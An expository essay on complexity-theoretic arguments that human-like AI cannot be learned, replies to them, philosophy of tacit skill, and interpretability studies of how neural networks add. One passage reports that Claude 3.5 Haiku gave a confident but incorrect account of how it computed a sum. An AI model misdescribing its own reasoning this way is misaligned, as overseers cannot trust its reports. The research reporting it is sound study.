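Dr Ingenia is an imaginary engineer who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning, under better conditions than any real engineer has. She can draw examples of situations paired with what people do in them. The examples contain no errors and come from exactly the right range of situations. She can also use any learning method at no cost, including ones nobody has invented yet.

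In the formal version, a string of n bits describes each situation, and another string, which may differ in length, describes each behaviour. A behaviour is appropriate to a situation if people might display it there. A probability distribution, D, determines how often each pair of situation and behaviour comes up. Van Rooij and colleagues call the problem AI-by-Learning. Ingenia can draw examples from D, and she is given a number, K, which represents her computer's memory. She has to find a program of at most K bits that picks appropriate behaviours more often than chance, by a non-negligible margin.

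If 256 of 1,024 possible behaviours are appropriate in each situation, a random choice succeeds 25% of the time. A margin over that rate is non-negligible if it shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n, the length of the situation in bits. A margin of 1/n qualifies, so for situations of 100 bits a success rate of 26% would be enough. Ingenia's method also counts as successful if it produces a good enough program in only one of every 100 runs.

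Van Rooij and colleagues allow all the programs she is looking for to be fast, so that any difficulty must come from finding the program rather than running it. Their result would therefore hold even if all human thinking were tractable.

### The reduction from Perfect-vs-Chance

Computer scientists often prove that a problem is intractable by showing that a fast method for it would also give a fast method for a known hard problem. For the hard problem, Van Rooij and colleagues use Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver can draw random n-bit strings, each labeled 0 or 1, and knows that one of two cases holds. In the perfect case, some fast program of at most k bits gives the right label every time. In the chance case, no program of at most k bits, fast or slow, does noticeably better than guessing. Any such program's success rate is at most 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and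 1, which is about 50.1% when c = 1/2 and n = 100.

The solver has to work out which case holds. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, even though the cases look easy to tell apart.

Now suppose that Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. She could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. She treats each string as a situation and its label as the only appropriate behaviour out of two, so chance is 50%. She sets K equal to k.
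2. She runs her method many times on examples from the given distribution.
3. She tests every program it returns on fresh examples and keeps the most accurate one.
4. If that program clearly beats chance, she answers that the perfect case holds. Otherwise she answers that the chance case holds.

Suppose n is 100 and, whenever a perfect program exists, each run has a 1 in 100 chance of producing a program that is right 51% of the time. In the perfect case, the probability that 1,000 runs all fail is about 1 in 23,000. In the chance case, no program the method returns can be right more than about 50.1% of the time. A test on a million fresh examples has a typical error of 0.05 percentage points, so it can easily distinguish 51% from 50.1%. The number of runs and tests grows only polynomially with n, so the procedure is fast.

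A fast method for AI-by-Learning would therefore give a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance, and through it for every NP-complete problem. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no such method exists, even one that makes random choices, but nobody has proved it. The theorem assumes they are right. It also covers only how the worst-case time grows with n, not the time needed for any particular n.

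### From the theorem to present AI systems

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that no system built so far or within the next few decades can have solved AI-by-Learning, because engineers either use fast methods or cut slow ones short. They say any such system will be a "decoy" that seems human but deviates from human behaviour in exponentially many situations. They conclude that companies are wrong to call human-level AI inevitable.

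They apply the same reasoning to single capacities such as language, perception and reasoning, because each has to cope with an unlimited range of situations. They also do not think engineers could build a mind piece by piece. If engineers could quickly build and join the pieces, they would have a fast method for building the whole, which the theorem rules out.

The paper presenting the theorem says some systems will look impressive because the tests are lenient. It cites studies from 2023 in which closer testing of speech recognisers and language models revealed errors that people do not make. But a young technology would make such errors whether or not the theorem was true. It is also hard to see what evidence could count against the paper's view, since its reply to anyone who finds an AI very human-like is that "you are not testing it critically enough".

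Van Rooij and colleagues object to what they call makeism, the belief that building a mind is enough to explain it. They want psychologists to keep the idea that thinking is computation. But they would rather use computer science to test theories of the mind, for example by proving that a proposed mental process would take too long for any brain.

### Guerzhoy's objection

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that nothing in the proof is about people. Replacing "human-like AI" with "recognising the objects in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs, changes no step of the mathematics. The proof would then make it intractable to learn to classify these photographs, yet a neural network learned to do so well in 2012. It would also make it intractable to learn whether an image's average brightness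 is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is an easy task because a program only has to average the brightness of the pixels.

Guerzhoy traces the error to D standing for two different things. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce AI-by-Learning, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof, D comes from an arbitrary case of Perfect-vs-Chance. A method that learns human behaviour might fail on that other distribution, in which case it would not solve Perfect-vs-Chance and there would be no contradiction. The appendix to the 2024 paper avoids the gap by requiring the method to work for any distribution. But AI-by-Learning then becomes the problem of learning any rule that a fast program can follow, and computer scientists have accepted since the 1980s that some of these rules are too hard to learn.

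The proof's only restriction on D is that a fast program must be able to generate the examples. Guerzhoy points out that this excludes very little. It allows a distribution in which people mostly utter ungrammatical strings, and one in which chess players ignore the rules.

He compares the mistake to calling a particular logic puzzle hard because puzzles of its general type are hard. In the satisfiability problem (SAT), the solver must make each letter true or false so that every condition in a list, such as "A or not B or C", holds. SAT is NP-complete, but it is easy if no condition mentions more than two letters, because each choice forces others in a chain. If one condition is "A or B", making A false forces B to be true. Van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

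The theorem's low standard of success adds to the doubt. Suppose 2% of situations are greetings, people answer a greeting with a greeting, and a random choice of behaviour is almost never appropriate. A hand-written program that returns greetings and otherwise picks at random then beats chance by nearly two percentage points. If greetings stay equally common as the situations grow more complex, this margin is non-negligible, and the program solves AI-by-Learning for human behaviour. The program is nothing like a human mind, but a theorem that applied to human behaviour would have to rule out finding even this program.

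For the same reason, the theorem does not give the intended lower bound on the difficulty of real engineering. Its setup makes Ingenia's task easier by giving her perfect data and a low standard, but harder by requiring her method to work on every distribution. The proof does not show that these two changes balance out.

### Could the proof be repaired?

A repaired proof would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has. Guerzhoy considers whether a proof could do without one, since people can carry out any algorithm with pencil and paper, including encryption, and some human behaviour might therefore be as hard to learn as a cipher. He replies that people have little working memory and usually write down the intermediate steps, which make learning easier if the training data include them. A task whose steps are missing from the data may be unnatural. For example,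 no learner can predict messages that someone encrypts with a secret random key as long as the message, but this implies little about whether it could learn to reason or talk. People may also run only algorithms that programmers have already written as code, which the learner could then find in its data.

Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that learning will succeed. He agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that no one has shown human-level AI to be inevitable. His reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem.

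The original authors do not seem to have answered Guerzhoy's objection in print. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, a later article that defends the same position, does not discuss the objection and still treats the theorem as established. It predicts that the sun will die before anyone creates human-level AI through machine learning.

### Three rules and one learner

A learner can fail on some rules and succeed on others. Suppose, for example, that it receives random 128-bit strings, each labelled yes or no, and then has to label new strings.

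| Rule | Length of its shortest program | Can a fast learner beat chance on new strings? |
|---|---|---|
| a separate coin toss for every string | about 2^128 bits | no, because the old labels carry no information about the new ones |
| the first bit of the string after encryption with a secret 128-bit key | short | no, if the cipher is secure |
| yes if more than half of the bits are 1 | short | yes |

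The cipher resembles the perfect case of Perfect-vs-Chance. A short, fast program labels every string correctly. Only one key almost certainly fits a few hundred labelled strings, so the learner has enough data, but it may have to try about 10^38 keys to find it.

The last rule corresponds to Guerzhoy's brightness example. Suppose a learner assumes that the label depends only on the number of 1s and changes once as this number rises. It then has to find only where the change occurs, which here is between 64 and 65. Each of these totals occurs in about 7% of random strings, so a hundred examples almost always include both. Once it has seen both, the learner labels every future string correctly.

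The same learner does no better than chance with the cipher, because its inductive bias, the assumption about counting, suits only the other rule. Guerzhoy expects that any proof about human-like AI would have to deal with such biases. Convolutional networks, for example, are probably easy to train on photographs because their design suits the structure of natural images. An equally suitable design for learning human behaviour may exist, even if a learner without the right bias would search forever.

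### The no-free-lunch theorem

The no-free-lunch theorem generalizes this point. Every learner has the same average accuracy on inputs it has not seen when all possible rules are given equal weight.

A rule that takes two bits and returns one bit has four possible inputs: 00, 01, 10 and 11. There are sixteen such rules. Suppose two learners have each seen that 00 gives 0 and 01 gives 1. Four rules fit what they have seen. One learner prefers rules that copy a single bit, so it predicts 0 for 10 and 1 for 11. The other prefers the rule "at least one bit is 1", so it predicts 1 for both.

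| Rule that fits the data | Output for 10 | Output for 11 | Correct predictions by the copying learner | Correct predictions by the "at least one" learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the second bit is 1 and the first is 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| copy the second bit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| exactly one bit is 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| at least one bit is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| average | | | 1 | 1 |

On average, each learner gets half its predictions right, the same as tossing a coin. A cleverer learner could not do better, because for every rule that gives 0 for an unseen input, another fits the data equally well and gives 1.

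The standard reply is that the world's problems are not a uniform sample of all possible rules. For inputs of ten bits there are 2^1024 rules, and fewer than one in 10^157 of them has a program of 500 bits or less. Almost all the rest have hardly any more pattern than a list of coin tosses. If animals faced problems drawn uniformly from all these rules, they would gain nothing by learning. The rules people want to learn come from physical processes and from other people, and have a great deal of structure. A learner that prefers structured rules can do well on them while doing badly on the others, which it almost never meets.

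Guerzhoy adds, following the philosopher David Hume, that past experience is a guide to the future because of how our universe happens to be, not because logic requires it. An argument that a machine cannot learn something in this universe therefore has to use evidence about this universe. But the reply does not show that any particular learner has the right bias for human thought, and Guerzhoy concedes that people may never find one that does.

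The Ingenia theorem covers a narrower set of rules than the no-free-lunch theorem, because its perfect case includes only rules with short, fast programs. That set still includes ciphers. Under the usual assumptions about hard problems, the proof shows that no fast learner can master every rule in the set. This does not make general problem-solving ability impossible, because someone can solve many unforeseen kinds of problem without being able to break every cipher.

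### Five arguments against language models

The Ingenia theorem is one of many arguments that language models have a permanent limit. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts these arguments into five types by what they claim about human-level language. The last column of the table below adds what each claim would leave open if true.

| Type | Claim | What it leaves open |
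|---|---|---|
| uncomputable | no Turing machine can produce human-level language | a physical process that no Turing machine can imitate |
| intractable | a program exists but takes far too long | programs that handle only easy cases |
| unlearnable | a fast program exists, but a language model cannot learn it from a feasible amount of data | writing the program by hand, or another kind of learner |
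| unrepresentable | no setting of a language model's numbers would produce it | a different design |
| category error | human-level language is not a computational process at all | systems that only imitate it |

Guerzhoy separates the claims that language is uncomputable or intractable from the cautious claims that it may be, because the definite claims require proof and the cautious ones are conjectures.

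Roger Penrose argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorems that human thought goes beyond what any Turing machine can compute. Critics who call language models "stochastic parrots" compare them to n-gram models, which choose each word based only on the previous few. An n-gram model with a fixed window cannot add two numbers of arbitrary length, because if the numbers are long enough, some of the digits it needs will lie outside the window. This is a proven limit on what n-gram models can represent, but it applies to language models only if they resemble n-gram models in this respect.

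Guerzhoy finds that surprisingly many arguments depend on learnability, including some that seem to be about something else, such as Yann LeCun's view that machines need a world model. A large enough neural network can represent a very wide range of mechanisms, so the question is whether training on text will produce an internal model of the world. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller predicted that no model trained only on text could complete "Three plus five equals". GPT-3 could do simple sums within the year. Either the model had become large enough to learn arithmetic from text, or text contains more information about the world than Bender and Koller thought.

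Guerzhoy gives the Ingenia theorem as the clearest example of an unlearnability argument. But he defines such arguments only in terms of the amount of data, while the difficulty in the theorem, as with the cipher, is mainly computing time.

### Fodor and the frame problem

The philosopher Jerry Fodor made an argument from intractability in his book *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000). It relies on the frame problem, the problem of working out which beliefs to change after something happens and which to leave alone. If someone carries a cup of coffee into another room, the coffee moves too, but the cup's colour and the price of coffee stay the same. People effortlessly ignore countless irrelevant facts like these, but a program needs some way to identify them as irrelevant.

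The difficulty is that almost any belief may turn out to matter. Van Rooij and colleagues give the example of a chess player who wonders why an opponent has angrily left the room and who later uses the event in a novel. Someone with 1,000 beliefs could check each one separately in 1,000 steps. But beliefs can also matter in combination, and 1,000 beliefs have more than 10^300 combinations.

The frame problem is intractable in general, and Fodor held that human-level thought requires solving it. Guerzhoy classifies this as a cautious claim of intractability, because Fodor did not claim that people always solve the problem exactly. People often forget relevant facts, and they are still the standard a machine would have to meet.

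This concession weakens the argument considerably. *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* describes the tractable cognition thesis, a widely held assumption in cognitive science. The thesis is that people have limited resources, so no theory can be right if it requires them to carry out a process that would take millions of years. If people think by computing, they must be solving an easier version of the frame problem, perhaps with heuristics that usually find the relevant beliefs. A machine could then solve that version too. Fodor's argument would still count against theories in which the mind checks everything it knows, and nobody has written down the heuristics that people use instead.

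### Evolution and childhood as evidence

Guerzhoy also has a general argument against claims of intractability. The Earth is a physical system, and it produced people who can speak. He argues that if producing such creatures is intractable unless P = NP, which would mean that NP-complete problems have fast methods, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He finds it more reasonable to doubt that P and NP differ, which is a minority view among computer scientists.

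This leaves out the possibility that evolution solved an easy case of a problem that is intractable in the worst case. Guerzhoy had used the same reasoning against the Ingenia theorem when he compared it to the logic puzzle. Evolution's one success therefore gives little reason to think that P = NP, but it is evidence against the claim that producing human-level ability is infeasible in practice.

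The evidence is limited even for that purpose. Evolution worked with an enormous number of organisms over billions of years, far longer than the few decades van Rooij and colleagues have in mind. Evolution also had no fixed target, whereas Ingenia has to match the behaviour of one particular species. And people could only ask the question on a planet where evolution had produced intelligence, so evolution's success here is weak evidence that success was likely. Guerzhoy mentions this selection effect but still regards an exponentially unlikely event as the worse explanation.

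Children are better evidence against the theorem than evolution is. A child learns to behave like other people within about twenty years, from far fewer examples than Ingenia could draw. The paper that presents the theorem accepts that cognition is computation, so a child's learning is also a computation, run on a brain with limited resources. Inborn tendencies do not exempt the child from the theorem, because Ingenia may use any method, including one with the same tendencies built in. If the theorem were true of human behaviour, children could not learn to behave like people even slightly better than chance.

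A defender of the theorem could answer that children cope only with situations of limited complexity, while the theorem concerns what happens as n grows without bound. But then the theorem also sets no limit on how well a machine could learn to handle the situations people face.

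## How networks add: is there a rule inside a learned skill?

Trained networks acquire skills that nobody wrote down as rules, much as children learn a grammar they can barely describe. Such a skill may still contain a rule that someone could find and write out. Some philosophers have argued that skill cannot consist in following rules, which would leave no rule to find. Addition is a good test because people already know a short procedure for it and researchers have examined the inner workings of several networks that learned to add.

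### The regress argument

Immanuel Kant gave an early version of the argument in his *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). Using a rule requires judging whether the case at hand falls under it. A second rule could specify when to apply the first, but applying the second rule takes judgement too. Kant concluded that judgement is a talent that people can practise but cannot acquire through instruction. A doctor may know many excellent rules of medicine and still misapply them, for lack of either this talent or experience with real cases.

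Gilbert Ryle made this into an argument about skill in "Knowing How and Knowing That" (1945). He was attacking the view that a person who acts intelligently first considers a proposition about how to act and then does what it prescribes. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To do something intelligently, a person must know how to do it.
2. Suppose that knowing how to do it consists in knowing a proposition, such as a rule.
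3. To use this knowledge, the person must first consider the proposition.
4. Considering a proposition is itself something people do intelligently or stupidly. They may, for example, pick a rule that has no bearing on the case.
5. The person must therefore first consider another proposition, about how to consider the first one, and so on without end.

Ryle rejected the second step because people do act intelligently, which they couldn't do if they first had to finish an infinite series of considerations. He pointed out that a chess player could memorise every maxim a master can offer and still play badly.

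Ryle also drew on an 1895 dialogue by Lewis Carroll, in which a tortoise accepts the two premises of an argument but not its conclusion. The tortoise asks Achilles to add a premise stating that the conclusion follows, accepts that premise too, and then asks for another. Adding premises will never be enough, because the tortoise still has to draw the conclusion.

### Where the regress stops

In "Knowing How" (2001), Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defend intellectualism, the view Ryle attacked. They deny the third step because people who open a door use their knowledge that turning the knob will open it, usually without considering any proposition. If a follower of Ryle replies that people consider the proposition automatically and without noticing, then considering it takes no more know-how than digesting food does, and the fourth step fails.

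Stanley and Williamson argue that someone who can ride a bicycle knows, of a certain way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride. She grasps this way practically, and may be able to say only "like this" while she demonstrates. Critics doubt that this differs much from what Ryle meant by knowing how. Even if Stanley and Williamson are right, their account does not help a programmer much, because the fact the cyclist knows may contain "this way" where a program needs a list of steps.

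Computers provide a simpler reply. Turing's machine has a table of instructions, but it doesn't need a second table explaining how to use the first. When it is in a given condition and reads a given symbol, its construction causes the next step. Jerry Fodor applied the same idea to people in 1968. A theory of how someone ties a shoelace can divide the task into smaller and smaller operations, and the regress stops at those so elementary that the nervous system just carries them out.

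The argument therefore proves only that no system can consult a rule for everything it does. A skill can still consist of a finite set of steps if the system performs some of them without consulting a rule. Kant's point about judgement still has some practical force. A machine's primitive operations respond to symbols such as 0 and 1, while a doctor's rules mention a weak pulse or a patient in distress, and someone has to find steps that connect the two. In GPS and Cyc, people avoided most of this work by describing each situation in symbols beforehand. Researchers have to investigate each skill separately to learn whether such steps exist and whether anyone can write them.

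### Skills that their owners cannot describe

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick out a familiar face among thousands but cannot say how. Polanyi called this tacit knowledge.

One of Polanyi's best examples comes from *Personal Knowledge* (1958). A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and the curve pushes the bicycle upright again. Polanyi worked out the rule that, for a given angle of tilt, the sharpness of the curve must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so a cyclist going twice as fast needs a curve only a quarter as sharp. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and it would not help a beginner, who has no time to calculate. But Polanyi's stating it shows that someone else can sometimes state the rule behind a skill when the person who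 has the skill cannot.

Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus argued in *Mind over Machine* (1986) that learners start with explicit rules and leave them behind as they become experts. A new driver changes gear at the speeds the instructor recommended, while an experienced driver changes gear by feel. This is a plausible description of what drivers are aware of, but it leaves open whether their nervous systems work by a process that a scientist could write down. The brothers also doubted that the process would look like rules about features people can name. Testing that claim requires examining the expert's internal workings, which is hard with a human brain, but researchers can read every number in a trained network.

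### Marr's two types of theory

Some skills may have no short description. The neuroscientist David Marr considered this possibility in his essay "Artificial Intelligence: A Personal View" (1977). Some problems have what he called a Type 1 theory, which states what has to be computed and why, separately from any method of computing it. Arithmetic, for example, defines the sum of two numbers, and a person can find it by adding columns and carrying, using an abacus or counting on fingers.

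Other problems may have only a Type 2 theory. Many processes act at once to solve them, and the simplest description of the solution may be a list of all these processes and how they interact. Marr's example was protein folding, in which many small forces act at once on a long chain of molecules. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted with high accuracy the final shapes of most proteins in an international test. It is a large trained network, so its success did not supply a short theory of folding.

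Marr recognised that researchers can never be quite sure that a problem lacks a Type 1 theory. Kolmogorov complexity helps to explain why. To prove that a skill has only a Type 2 theory, someone would have to prove that no much shorter program produces the same behaviour. By Chaitin's theorem, a formal system cannot prove this for programs beyond some length. The belief that a skill has no short theory may be right, but the only evidence for it is failed attempts to find one.

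Marr's types classify problems, and a system may solve a Type 1 problem in a complicated way. Addition has a simple theory, but a network that learns to add may still compute sums through many interacting processes.

### Addition on a circle

The clearest case of a rule inside a learned skill comes from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which trained a small network to add modulo 113. This works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 plus 20 gives 7, because the count returns to 0 at 113. The network was a one-layer transformer, the type of network behind language models, with 512 neurons. A neuron is a unit that produces one number, its activation, from the numbers it receives. The network received each of the 113 numbers as an unrelated symbol, so nothing in its input indicated that 5 comes after 4.

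The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon gave the right answer for nearly all of the training pairs but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to almost 100%. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

Nanda and colleagues used the Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into regular waves, to see what the network had learned. Only five frequencies contributed significantly to the network's calculations. At each frequency, the network places the numbers around a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles.

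The method is easier to follow with smaller numbers. Suppose that a network adds 5 and 4 modulo 7, for which the right answer is 2, and that it uses only one frequency. It goes through three steps:

1. It places the numbers 0 to 6 evenly around a circle, about 51.4° apart. The angle for 5 is then A = 257.1°, and the angle for 4 is B = 205.7°. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, which are −0.22 and −0.97 for A, and −0.90 and −0.43 for B.
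2. It finds the cosine and sine of the combined angle from two identities of school trigonometry:
   - cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) ≈ −0.22
   - sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) ≈ 0.97
3. It gives each possible answer, with angle C, the score cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C. This equals the cosine of the difference between the two angles, so it is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others.

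The combined angle is 462.8°, or one full turn and 102.8°, which is the position of 2. Because the circle closes on itself, the network does not need a separate step to subtract 7. The table gives the scores for this frequency and for a second one, at which each number moves two places around the circle instead of one.

| Possible answer | Score at the first frequency | Score at the second frequency | Total |
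|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores only 0.38 higher than the closest wrong answers. The second frequency puts different numbers next to each other, so adding its scores widens the gap to 1.60. The effect is larger modulo 113, where any single frequency gives two wrong answers a score of 0.998. Adding the scores at five frequencies makes the right answer stand out.

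Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network. They replaced the activations of 433 neurons with formulas built from sines and cosines of a single frequency. The network's loss, a measure of its error, rose by only 3%, and its accuracy did not change. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output increased the loss considerably, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%. The written rule therefore performs slightly better than the network the researchers extracted it from.

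The measurements also explain the delay. In the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs. Over the next 8,000, the trigonometric method gradually formed, but accuracy on new pairs stayed low. The memorised answers then faded, and accuracy jumped. The cause seems to be weight decay, which keeps shrinking the network's numbers during training and so favours solutions that work with small ones. Weight decay is an inductive bias, and the networks did not learn to generalise from such limited data without it or a similar pressure. People therefore specified the preference that led to the rule without specifying the rule itself.

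Other networks solve the same problem differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier work in which changing the training settings led to qualitatively different mechanisms. Researchers named the method described above the "Clock" and a rival method the "Pizza". The Pizza averages the positions of the two numbers on the circle. For 5 and 4, the average lies in the direction of four and a half places, which is half the sum, so the network doubles the angle to get the full sum.

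Further research supports the finding that small networks use waves for modular addition. *Assign and Add* (2026) reports an almost perfect match between the theoretical waves and the numbers that enter the neurons of a network trained on a more complex version of the task. In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026), networks learned modular arithmetic in two artificial languages. For each language, a handful of waves was enough to preserve the network's performance, and the network did not perform well without them. The experiment did not establish that the networks used the same frequencies or the same full mechanism in both languages. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains why the waves appear so reliably by a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which some parts of a randomly initialised network start with an advantage.

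### How language models add

Language models learn ordinary addition from text that is mostly about other things, so there is less reason to expect a tidy rule inside them. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for such a rule in four models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They used short problems such as "226 − 68 =", in which each number was a single token, the unit of text a model reads and writes.

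The main method was activation patching, in which a researcher runs a model on two different problems and copies one component's output from one run into the other. If the answer changes, the component matters. In Llama3-8B, the researchers used this method to find a set of components that accounted for 96% of the model's performance on arithmetic. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to get the right answers.

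Many of these neurons respond to patterns that a person can recognise. One responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond, for example, when the first number is even. No single neuron identifies the answer, but their effects add up. For 226 − 68, a rule that favours 150 to 180 and a rule that favours numbers ending in 8 would together leave 158, 168 and 178. A third rule with a different range could then favour 158. Nikankin and colleagues called this mechanism a "bag of heuristics" and placed it between a general algorithm and memorised answers.

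The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one kind of heuristic, then switched off all the neurons of one kind at a time. On problems to which that heuristic applied, accuracy started at 95% and fell by 29% on average, more than on other problems. Accuracy was unlikely to fall to zero because each problem draws on several heuristics. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off the 25 best-matching neurons in each layer reduced accuracy almost to zero, both at the end of training and at earlier stages. The heuristics developed gradually, and no other method seemed to precede them.

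On average, more heuristics applied to the problems Llama3-8B got wrong than to those it got right, but their combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker. Nikankin and colleagues chose the categories for classifying neurons by looking for patterns that made sense to them, so a neuron that fits the label "even first number" may do something more complicated that happens to coincide with that pattern.

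In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported a more orderly arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku in the company's Transformer Circuits Thread. They broke the model's activity into features, which are patterns of activation that often have a recognisable meaning, and traced how these influenced one another. For 36 + 59, one path estimates that the sum is near 92, while another computes the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. The model appears to have memorised this part of the addition table, as many people do. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so the estimate only has to be within five of the right answer, and 95 is the only such number that close to 92.

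The model also uses the feature for adding 6 and 9 in text that isn't written as a sum. In a table of astronomical observations, the feature is active when the model predicts that a measurement starting at minute 6 will end at minute 45, after earlier ones lasted 38 or 39 minutes. It also helps the model predict the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected if the feature performs this addition.

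When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer to 36 + 59, its reply described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. But the trace showed the same two parallel paths as before. The researchers explain that the model learned to give explanations by imitating those in its training data, which is a different process from learning to add. The model's skill at addition is therefore tacit knowledge, accompanied by a clear but incorrect account of the method.

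Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that language models use a version of the Clock. On all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. The models did worse with larger numbers, whereas adding columns and carrying would get every sum right.

The models represent numbers as points along a generalised helix, similar to a spiral staircase. The position along its length increases with the number, while the position around it repeats. The helix combines circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The circle of period 2 separates odd from even numbers, and the circle of period 10 tracks the last digit. On the circle of period 10, 36 lies at six tenths of a turn and 59 at nine tenths. Adding these gives one and a half turns, which is the position of numbers ending in 5.

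To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, then restored its internal state for the right one. This raised the score of the right answer by 8.34 units at the best layer. Inserting a nine-term approximation based on the helix instead raised the score by 7.21, while an approximation using powers of the number instead of waves raised it by only 3.09. The helix did less well at explaining how the model multiplies by 1.5 or divides by 5 and drops the remainder.

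In GPT-J, a few components in layers 9 to 14 bring the two numbers together, layers 14 to 18 build the helix for their sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect the middle layers use the same trigonometric identities as the small network, but they could not isolate this step. They also say the Clock may be one of several methods the models use together, especially in Llama3.1-8B, where the helix for the sum explained less.

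| Account | How the answer arises | What remains unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | many small rules each raise the scores of the answers that fit them | neurons whose patterns people cannot identify |
| Transformer Circuits Thread | a rough estimate and an exact last digit, computed in parallel | how the model recognises that a text calls for addition |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | rotation on circles, combined with position on a line | the step that combines the two rotations |

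The three accounts overlap. A neuron that responds whenever a sum ends in 5 counts as a heuristic in the first, as part of the exact path in the second, and as a detector of a position on the circle of period 10 in the third. Nikankin and colleagues regard the waves as only part of the mechanism, partly because they also studied subtraction, multiplication and division. For addition alone, the waves seem to give a shorter description of what many of the heuristics have in common.

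### One adder for months, weekdays and numbers

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) provides better evidence that at least one language model has a single, reusable way of adding. To answer questions such as which month comes six months after August, Llama-3.1-8B treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. It does not move six places around a circle of months, as the small network would, even though earlier work had found that it arranges the months in a circle.

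Feucht and colleagues confirmed this by copying internal states between problems. When they moved the state for "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model answered February. Moving the state for six months after August into a plain sum made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114. In more than 60% of such tests, the model produced the number the account predicts or that number plus 100.

The tests also showed why the model gets some questions wrong, such as which month comes twenty months after October. In 63% of tests on questions it got wrong, its internal state still contained the correct sum, such as 30. In those cases, it could add the numbers but had trouble converting the sum to a month.

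The same 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer, do the adding for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. They fall into groups, each of which handles one of the periods found in earlier work. Feucht and colleagues then used the waves they had found in plain sums to change the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours. This worked only when they made the waves ten times stronger than normal, which suggests that other parts of the model also influence the answer.

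The result makes the bag of heuristics look more organised, at least for small sums in this model. People could write the neurons' main job as a short rule, and the model applies that rule to questions that do not look like arithmetic. But the reuse has limits, according to a 2025 study cited in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026). Researchers identified the connections that carry the numbers to the end of a simple sum, where the model computes the answer, and found that the same connections were not enough for word problems or computer code.

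Longer sums seem to require something like carrying. A model usually writes an answer from left to right, so it has to account for a carry before it writes the column that produces it. In 47 + 38, the first digit of the answer is 8 instead of 7 because 7 and 8 make more than 9. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) examined sums of several numbers and found that a model's internal states form groups according to the next digit of the answer. Within each group, the states divide further according to the carry, and errors are most common near the borders between groups.

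How a model splits numbers into tokens also affects the method it learns. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), a network that has to write a long answer in blocks of three digits must compute each block modulo 1,000, so it learns to represent numbers on circles. If every answer fits in one token, several methods work, and which one the network learns depends on the training procedure and on chance. A mechanism found in one network therefore cannot be assumed to exist in another, even though the theory of addition is the same for both.

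### Artificial Addition and the missing insight

Before these studies, someone could have looked at a network's millions of numbers and concluded that its skill contained no rule. Yudkowsky's parable *Artificial Addition* also warns against this kind of inference. In its imaginary world, engineers type in sums by hand, and experts explaining why machines add so badly treat gaps in people's understanding as facts about arithmetic itself. One expert says the problem is too hard for humans ever to solve, another wants to wait for computers as powerful as the brain, and a third appeals to Gödel's theorem and quantum physics.

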